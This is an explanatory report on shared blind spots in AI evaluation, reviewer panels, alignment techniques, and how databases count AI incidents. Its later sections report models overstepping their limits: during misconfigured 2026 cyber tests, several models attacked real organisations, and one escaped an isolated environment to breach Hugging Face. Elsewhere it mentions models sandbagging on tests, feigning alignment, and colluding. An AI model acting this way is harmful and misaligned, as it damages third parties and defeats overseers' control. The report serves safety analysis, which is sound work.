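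Even if the two coding tests have independent errors, the extra questions make the coding score more precise but don't justify giving coding more weight. An evaluator can keep that precision without the extra weight by averaging the two coding tests first and then combining the result with the science score. In the earlier example, this gives Model X a score of 65 and Model Y a score of 70.

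## When several AI evaluations or reviewers fail together

People can double-count passes as well as failures. If three reviewers pass an AI system but share a blind spot, their agreement may be only slightly stronger evidence of safety than a single pass. Treating the passes as three independent pieces of evidence can lead a developer to release a dangerous system, which is a more serious outcome than the unnecessary inspection that can result from counting a failure twice.

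### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming. Several programmers each write a version of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method dates from 1978, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Its supporters expected programmers to make different mistakes, so that two correct versions would outvote a faulty one.

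The idea of redundancy came from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not carry over directly to software, because software fails through faults in its design.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. It used 27 versions, written independently by programmers at two universities. Each version ran a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for engineers. The versions were extremely reliable individually, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that two or more failed on the same input much more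 often than they would have if their failures were independent. The 1986 paper rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem the programmers had worked on.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 27 versions fails on one test in ten thousand. The versions form 351 pairs, and if failures were independent, we would expect only about 3.5 joint failures across all pairs in a million tests. A few hundred joint failures would rule out independence, even though every version passed 99.99% of its tests.

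Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, summarise an explanation that Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave in 1985. Some inputs are hard for every version, even if the versions share no code. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input. Over all inputs,

P(one version fails) = E(θ)

P(two versions both fail) = E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ),

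where E is the average and Var the variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice versions fail together more often than E(θ)² suggests.

Suppose 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each version fails on a tenth of the remaining 1%. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. A given pair fails together on 0.01%, a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions is wrong on at most 0.028% of inputs. This is less than a third of the failure rate of one version, but the rate would have been 0.0003% if failures were independent.

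The 2026 blog post reports that people have started experimenting again with writing many versions of the same program, because AI has made this much cheaper. If one AI model writes all the versions, they can also share errors that come from the model misunderstanding the specification.

### A model of reviewers with a shared blind spot

Ghanem and Al-Bander study AI agents that audit other AI agents. They adapt the beta-factor model, which engineers use for redundant pumps, to reviewers that share components such as an underlying AI model or a set of tools. Let γ be the chance that a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault. If that does not happen, each reviewer misses the fault independently with probability q. Then

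P(one reviewer misses) = γ + (1 − γ)q

P(all k reviewers miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and half of those misses have a shared cause. Then γ is 0.05 and q is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

| Reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | practically zero | 5.0% |

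Three reviewers therefore miss 50 faults in a thousand instead of one, and seven more reviewers of the same kind would catch almost none of those 50. Adding one reviewer with entirely separate blind spots would reduce the number missed from 50 to about five if it also missed 10% of faults, and to 20 even if it missed 40%.

The model assumes that a shared cause is certain to defeat every reviewer and that different shared components cause misses independently. It also implies that reviewers with nothing in common have uncorrelated misses, which contradicts Eckhardt and Lee's point about hard inputs. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and accept that the 5% floor in such a calculation is an upper bound.

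Two models can have the same 10% miss rate for each reviewer and the same correlation of 0.44 between any two reviewers, but differ in how often a large panel fails. In the first model, a shared cause makes every reviewer miss the same faults. In the second, faults vary smoothly in difficulty. Two reviewers both miss 4.9% of faults in either model, but nine reviewers all miss 4.6% in the first and only 0.9% in the second. Data on pairs of reviewers therefore cannot show how well a large panel will do. That requires observing at least three reviewers on the same faults.

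The paper's estimates for audits are also calculated from inputs the authors chose. One estimate assumes that an internal team audits an agent using a second agent from the same model family. If the second agent shares 90% of its misses with the audited agent and the team reports 60% of what it catches, the team would report 5.9% of the faults that the audited agent missed and that left a record. Other plausible inputs give between 2.0% and 15.7%. Nobody has yet measured the fraction of shared misses in real audits of this kind.

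### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second dataset of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, mostly with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

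Models can choose the same wrong answer more than random choice would predict because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. A wrong answer key, like those in the benchmarks discussed earlier, would also make good models appear to share an error when they were right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models in its sample missed 160 of more than 12,000 questions. The models often disagreed about the answers to these questions, so answer-key errors probably do not explain all of the misses.

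Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for both factors. Models from different companies can also fail together. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

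Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 90%, the simplest version of the correction gives

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44,

where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account. Across 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The cause is unknown. A preliminary analysis suggested that the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

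Shared errors can also arise outside language models. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, built models to study the risk of simultaneous failures. Two of them work for Munich Re, a reinsurer with an interest in losses that occur together. The errors of three of their methods for predicting house prices had correlations above 0.7. Two image networks with similar designs often failed together, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of model. Errors were more widely correlated among language models that the researchers had trained further on financial news.

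The errors were observed on real data, but the models were made for the experiment. The researchers used small samples and did not try to make the models accurate, so the exact correlations may not apply to commercial products.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use one AI model to mark another's answers, and some use a panel of models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people.

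The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gave the panel the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes. On the main test, the panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges with the same individual error patterns voted independently, the panel was right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the actual panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

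The 94% figure comes from a simulation, but the counts of joint failures come from the judges' actual answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), so a developer who treated unanimous agreement as near-certainty would have been far too confident.

These results also allow a rough check of the common-shock model. The judges' average error rate was 32.5%. The last three rows give the predictions of three models that use this rate, and the last two models also use the observed correlation.

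| | All nine right | All nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, out of 1,000 items | 290 | 51 |
| Independent judges | 29 | fewer than 1 |
| One shared cause defeats all judges | 116 | 158 |
| Items vary smoothly in difficulty | 288 | 47 |

The model with varying difficulty fits far better than the common-shock model, which predicts three times as many joint failures as occurred. The floor in the earlier example of three reviewers could therefore also be too high. But nine judges failed together over a thousand times as often as independent judges would have.

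People disagreed about many of the study's items, so a "wrong" answer may be a reasonable minority view. This ambiguity does not fully explain the low effective number, which was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed and 2.0 on a separate test with fixed answers. The panel's models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones could be more or less alike.

Most of the obvious remedies did not help. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

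Comparing a panel with its best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because an evaluator needs the correct answers to know which judge is best. The panel beat the average judge by about 4.5 points, so it was a reasonable choice for someone who couldn't rank its members.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result with 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Majority voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives. An evaluator could send every disagreement to a human expert, who might recognize that answer as correct. This would mean more work for the experts, and they would still not see the questions on which every model made the same mistake.

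### Reviewers who read the same evidence

Different AI models can still fail together if they all rely on the same bad data. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers AI agents that need approval from several reviewers before a risky action, such as shutting down a copy of a database. If three of five reviewers must approve, and three of the five rely on the same out-of-date monitoring data, that one fault can be enough to authorise a harmful action.

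He and Yu measure this by the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to get an action approved. In the example, that number is one, even though there are five votes. If two approvals out of three are enough, three different models that read the same data source also score one, while a single model that reads three separate sources scores two. The second score is higher only because it leaves out faults in the model itself, so it depends on which faults the analyst thought to list.

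They prove that adding reviewers cannot raise this number if the number of approvals needed stays the same, because more reviewers mean more ways to reach the threshold. Even if reviewers are fully independent and each approves a bad action 10% of the time, three out of three will approve it 0.1% of the time, while at least three out of five will do so 0.9% of the time.

The paper supports its argument with proofs and simulations. These show what follows if faults spread along the paths in the model, but they do not measure how often reviewers fail together in real systems. A reviewer exposed to bad data will also not necessarily accept it. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks that others can use to test real models.

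### Several evaluations behind one capability decision

A single test rarely settles a decision under a policy such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a developer may cite several tests of dangerous abilities that the model failed. Each low score offers some reassurance that the model is safe.

In a hypothetical example, a developer must decide whether a model could break into well-defended computer networks. The developer gives the model a set of hacking puzzles, asks it to exploit known software flaws, lets it attack a simulated network and has security experts work with it for a week. One fault could lower several of the results, even though these look like four different kinds of evidence.

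| Shared fault | Results it could affect | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts draw out only part of the model's ability | All four | Pay another team to get higher scores |
| A software tool cuts off long outputs | First three | Run a known solution through the tool |
| An AI grader rejects unusual but successful attacks | First three | Have people re-mark a sample |
| The model recognises tests and deliberately does badly | All four | Compare its results on tasks that resemble ordinary work |

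When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. An older model used as a grader could therefore hide the improvement that a capability test is meant to detect.

The effect on the decision can be large. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. Each test misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and always gives a safe model a low score.

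| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before testing | 20% |
| One low score | 4.8% |
| Four low scores, independent misses | 0.04% |
| Four low scores, half of misses shared | 2.4% |
| The same four, after checks cut the shared-miss rate from 10% to 2% | 0.5% |

If half of the misses have a shared cause, the chance that the model is dangerous is 2.4%, about 60 times what the developer would calculate by treating the tests as independent. A fifth test of the same kind would barely change that figure, so the developer would gain more from checking the prompts, tools and grader. The 2.4% assumes, as the common-shock model does, that a shared cause makes every test miss the danger.

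Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case is often a tree, with a main claim at the top and evidence for it on separate branches. If each of the four tests has its own branch, a reader may assume that the tests are independent. A better version states "the tests drew out the model's full ability" as a separate claim that all four branches depend on. Readers can then see that the case fails if that claim has no evidence, no matter how many tests support the rest.

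Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a way to record such dependence in an audit. They give the auditor three grades from 0 to 3, based on who controls it, how many technical components it shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a supplier will not disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

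The lowest grade is easy to read but loses information, as the authors admit. In their calculations, some combinations with a low overall grade detect more faults than others with a higher one. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Shared blind spots also matter for the methods that developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one. In Dung and Mai's table, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

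- AI abilities grow very far or very suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
- Narrow further training makes a model misbehave more broadly.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Models carry the wrong lessons from training into new situations.

The two techniques that use AI feedback are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. A developer who combined all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide.

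Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is feigning good behaviour. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to the table, the two methods share only one definite weakness, which is that models may carry the wrong lessons into new situations. It is not yet known whether debate would work in practice.

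The table's entries are judgements rather than measurements, and some are debatable. For example, the table leaves open whether rapid progress is a weakness for Scientist AI, a proposed system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own, but the text concludes that it is. Two techniques that share a weakness will not necessarily fail on the same occasion. Deception might defeat one early in training and another much later, or not at all. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

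### The case for diversity and its limits

The strongest evidence for using different models is the harm caused by using similar ones. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger rival as 67% correct, although the rival scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

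The same study found that when a strong model learned from a weaker model's answers, it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. Much of this relationship reflected differences in accuracy, but some remained after the researchers allowed for them. They could not show that the different mistakes caused the improvement, because they had no way to make one model less similar to the other without also changing its ability.

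Using different reviewers helps only if they differ in the part that would fail. Hiring an outside firm helps if employees might suppress bad news, but does little if the firm relies on the same model. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an outside firm that uses the same model family as the system under audit finds and reports 8.9% of missed faults in the worst case. An internal team with different models, automatic rule checks and tamper-proof records finds and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% if the models are assumed to be less different. These figures depend on the chosen inputs.

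Rule checks and human experts can avoid shared errors that would remain after a change of model. A fixed program that compares an invoice with an order will not share a language model's misreading of the text, but it will miss anything its author did not think to check, and it can read the same corrupted file. People also find many of the same cases hard. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people was worth four to six independent votes, which was better than the AI judges.

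Adding different reviewers also raises the number of false alarms if any one of them can block a release. Three independent reviewers who each wrongly object to 5% of safe systems will block about 14% of them, while three identical reviewers would block 5%. If developers respond by requiring two objections to block a release, a dangerous fault that only one reviewer can detect will again get through.

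## Counting AI incidents that have a common cause

Claims about how often AI systems do harm often rely on public databases of AI incidents, whose totals depend on what their compilers treat as one incident. In 2026, for example, models from three developers broke into outside organisations' systems during tests that the same firm had built. These cases can add from one to nine incidents to a total, depending on whether the compiler counts causes, organisations, disclosed incidents or test runs.

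### What the databases count

Editors maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID) by hand, using two main kinds of record. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident ID is the editors' short account of one event, and they attach every report about the event to it. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database then held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, so counting each report as a separate incident would have made the total about four times too high.

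The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules for editors. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is another report on the same incident. Editors normally file lawsuits, recalls and apologies under the original incident too.

A separate event can be a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same AI system and substantially similar causes and harms. If it doesn't meet all three criteria, editors can still link the two incidents as related, but Atherton and McGregor warn that this doesn't prove a common cause. Editors can also create a new incident instead of a variant if merging would hide that the events involved different locations or people. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of incident IDs how many causes there were.

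The variant test works poorly for faults outside the model. Suppose a faulty software connector makes two companies' chatbots delete customers' files. The causes and harms are alike, but the chatbots are different systems, so the second event would probably not count as a variant. An editor could argue, however, that the connector is the system that matters, since the guide's definition of an AI system includes tools and workflows.

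The AIID also deliberately allows some incidents to overlap. A coordinated campaign can have its own incident ID while one attack within it has another. The separate ID helps people find the attack, but anyone who adds up the IDs will count the attack twice.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each entry begins as a cluster of news articles about the same event. Language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. The software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another model determines whether the new cluster belongs with any of them.

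The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so the monitor may count an event again when a trial or a new finding brings it back into the news. An editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID) would add the new article to the existing incident.

The OECD monitor listed about 14,783 incidents and hazards in a version with entries from May 2026, while the AIID had reached incident number 1618 by the end of July, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Much of the difference must come from the monitor's inclusion of hazards and its automated search, so it does not measure double-counting.

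### The 2026 breaches, counted several ways

Developers test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by giving it a simulated network to break into. The security firm Irregular builds such tests for several developers. In some of them, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet, and a few models then attacked real organisations.

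Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents the company found in a review of 141,006 test runs. On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which the first review had missed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a case on 4 August. According to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration had given its Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model had then exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. Meta had not released a full report.

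| Model | Developer | Test runs | Organisations breached | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 4 | 1 | Misconfiguration in Irregular's test |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 1 | Misconfiguration in Irregular's test |
| Internal research model | Anthropic | 1 | 1 | Misconfiguration in Irregular's test |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1 | At least 1 | Misconfiguration in a test by the same partner |
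| OpenAI models | OpenAI | At least 1 | 1 | Misconfiguration in Irregular's test |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | At least 1 | 1 | Misconfiguration by Meta's evaluator |

The table has six incidents and at least nine test runs, but adding up the organisations may count one of them twice. In the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one such accidental match and reports that different customers' models attacked the same site, so the two developers' cases probably involved the same organisation.

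The Meta and January cases could also overlap with others, so there may have been as few as three organisations, or at least six if none of the cases overlap. The number of affected systems could be higher. In the Mythos 5 case, the model's code ran on 15 outside systems, although Anthropic counts only one organisation as breached.

Causes are harder to count. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, quotes a spokesperson for Irregular who called the three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In its later post, Irregular traced the issue to a single scenario and described the disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents can share a root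 cause and still be separate.

Woodward is right if the purpose is to count harm, because each organisation had its own breach to repair. Irregular's account also conflicts with Anthropic's, in which the first three incidents came from three different scenarios. If both companies mean the same fault, it was probably the open internet connection rather than the scenario.

Irregular made these statements before Anthropic disclosed the January incident, so the statements can't establish its cause. Anthropic attributes all four of its incidents to a misconfiguration in tests by the same partner. The misconfiguration could be one error that lasted for months or a similar error on two occasions.

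The open connection was only part of the explanation. The Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases also depended on the matching name, and all the cases depended on what the models did once online. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). It mainly blamed the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

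By September, Anthropic had changed its view and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

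Closing the connection would have prevented all these breaches, but it would not have changed how the models reason. If each problem that needs its own repair counts as a separate cause, as in the NRC's rulings on scrams, the breaches had at least two causes. An analyst who records only the misconfiguration would miss the weakness in the models' reasoning, which could matter in the next test.

Merging every case in which a model went beyond its test would go too far. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 events in its own tests, two of them involving an OpenAI model, according to OpenAI. The institute had deliberately connected those tests to the internet and told The Record that no harm had occurred. In an earlier case, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fixing Irregular's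 settings would not have prevented the institute's events or the Hugging Face break-in.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic began its review because of the Hugging Face case. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Because one disclosure led to others, the cases became public within a few weeks of each other, although Anthropic's alone went back to January.

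A database that dates incidents by their news coverage would therefore show a burst in the summer. The AIID uses the date of the event when editors can establish it. The OECD's monitor covers Anthropic's first three incidents together in one entry dated 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The entry also mentions new security measures, so it probably came from coverage of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted the day before. An AIID editor could reasonably have recorded three separate incidents, because they involved different organisations and models.

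### How record linkage finds duplicate reports

Drug regulators have a long-standing problem with duplicates, because a doctor, a patient and a manufacturer may all report the same reaction. Record linkage is a statistical method for finding such reports. For each field, the analyst estimates m, the probability that two reports of the same event agree, and u, the probability that two unrelated reports agree by chance. The score is

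log₂(m/u) if the field agrees, and log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) if it does not.

If the fields are independent, the scores add up. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Field | Agree if same event (m) | Agree by chance (u) | Score if they agree | Score if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 50% | 1.0 | −4.6 |
| Age | 90% | 2% | 5.5 | −3.3 |
| Date of reaction | 80% | 0.1% | 9.6 | −2.3 |
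| Drug | 95% | 1% | 6.6 | −4.3 |
| Reaction | 85% | 2% | 5.4 | −2.7 |

Two reports that agree on every field score 28.1, which means that their agreement is about 280 million times as likely if they describe the same event as if they describe different events. A score this high is necessary because a database of a million reports contains about 500 billion pairs. If 50,000 of those pairs are duplicates, a pair that scores 28.1 has about a 97% chance of being one. If one report gives the wrong age, the score falls to 19.3 and the chance falls to 6%.

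The World Health Organization's global database of suspected drug reactions uses a method called vigiMatch to find duplicate reports. It scores pairs of reports by comparing details such as the patient's age and sex, the country, the date and outcome of the reaction, the drugs and the symptoms. A match on a rare drug adds more to the score than a match on a common one. Niklas Norén and colleagues, who developed the method, reported in 2007 that it found 63% of known duplicates in a test, and that 71% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. Staff therefore still have to check the flagged pairs, and many duplicates remain.

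Record linkage does not find separate events with the same cause. Suppose a contaminated batch of a drug harms two women of different ages a month apart. Their reports match on sex, drug and reaction but differ on age and date, so they score 7.3 and the software keeps them separate. This is correct, because two people were harmed. Someone would have to compare the batch numbers or test the drug to discover the common cause.

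The same problem would arise with the AI breaches. Software that compared the model, developer, date and organisation would probably match two articles about the Opus 4.7 case, but it would not match that case with the Mythos 5 case, because those fields don't include the settings of the test environment.

The OECD's comparison of summaries could lead to the opposite mistake of counting two events as one. Two summaries about models that entered a company's systems during a misconfigured test would be very similar, even if the companies and the misconfigurations were different. Similar wording also doesn't establish that two events had the same cause.

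### What reporting laws require

AI incident reporting was still not widely used in November 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

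Each report covers an event and has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to state an underlying cause, and there is no set response when reports reach a certain number.

Most categories in SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The breaches in Irregular's tests would probably not qualify, because the developers reported no injuries and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

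SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people from a single incident, so counting several events as one incident can bring them over the threshold. If one fault seriously injured 30 people in each of two cities, the 60 injuries would exceed the threshold only if the state treated them as one incident. If a rule instead required a response after a certain number of incidents, merging them would make a response less likely.

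Once Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies, providers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident when they establish that their system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. They may not yet know why the system failed. For example, a provider could know that its software had denied patients treatment without knowing whether the fault lay in the training data or an update. It can submit an incomplete report first, but it must then investigate and take corrective action.

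Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis in their reports of serious incidents, and to update the reports until the incident is resolved. They can add similar incidents that occur within the reporting period to the report on the first one. A regulator who counted these reports would undercount the incidents, so each report should state how many it covers.

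Neither the AI Act nor the code requires the authorities to take a specific action after a set number of incidents. For now, double-counting in these systems is more likely to distort published trends and judgements about a developer than to trigger an automatic response. That would change if a regulator adopted a rule such as an audit after three incidents in a year. Anthropic would then face an audit if the regulator counted its four incidents, but not if it counted only the one known misconfiguration.

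### Separate identifiers for events and causes

Each record could have one identifier for the event and another for its cause, so that events with the same cause share the second identifier. Readers could then count either events or causes, and could see that six breaches came from a few faults.

The 2026 cases are a useful test because the information arrived in stages. This table counts only the causes of the internet access.

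| Date | New information | Events | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents with one misconfiguration | 3 | 1 |
| 4 August | OpenAI reports a case from the same testing environment | 4 | 1 |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms a case; Irregular attributes it to the same issue | 5 | 1, or 2 if Irregular is wrong |
| 9 September | Anthropic adds the January case | 6 | 1 to 3 |

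The events keep their identifiers, and only their links to causes change. While causes are uncertain, the number of causes counted depends on how unexplained events are labeled. If each event gets its own cause identifier, the count will start too high and fall as investigators connect the events. If all unexplained events share one cause identifier, separate faults will be counted as one.

An analyst can also use probabilities, as the NRC's analysts do for uncertain common-cause failures. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the Meta case resulted from the first misconfiguration and a 70% chance that the January case did, and that otherwise each had its own cause. The expected number of causes is then 1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.4. Publishing the range of one to three alongside this figure would show how much still depends on the investigation.

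One cause identifier per incident would be too few. The Opus 4.7 incident needs at least three, for the open connection, the matching name and the model's reckless behaviour. With only one, the editor would have to choose between the July and September explanations, although both are partly right. Each link between an incident and a cause should also record who proposed the cause, when, and how well the evidence supports it.

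Keeping the old links helps people judge past decisions fairly. A regulator who reviewed the incidents in August would have relied on Anthropic's first explanation. If the database replaced that explanation in September, the regulator's decision could look careless even though it was reasonable given the information available. The OECD's monitor has a related weakness. Its software writes an entry's summary when it adds the entry, so a cause that investigators establish later may never appear in the summary.

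The organisations that know most about a cause often have an interest in how others count and attribute the incidents. Irregular looks better if six breaches are counted as a single issue, and a developer looks better if the cause lies with its contractor. The AIID's editors record public allegations without judging whether they are true, so they could record a cause only as an allegation. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. That may establish the causes of Anthropic's four incidents, but an investigator would also need records from Irregular, OpenAI and Meta to determine whether the other cases had the same cause.

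Event and cause identifiers would still not show how many organisations the models breached, because the developers have kept most of the names private. A regulator could solve this by giving each affected organisation a confidential code. If the OpenAI and Opus 4.7 records had the same code, readers would know that both cases involved the same organisation without learning its name.
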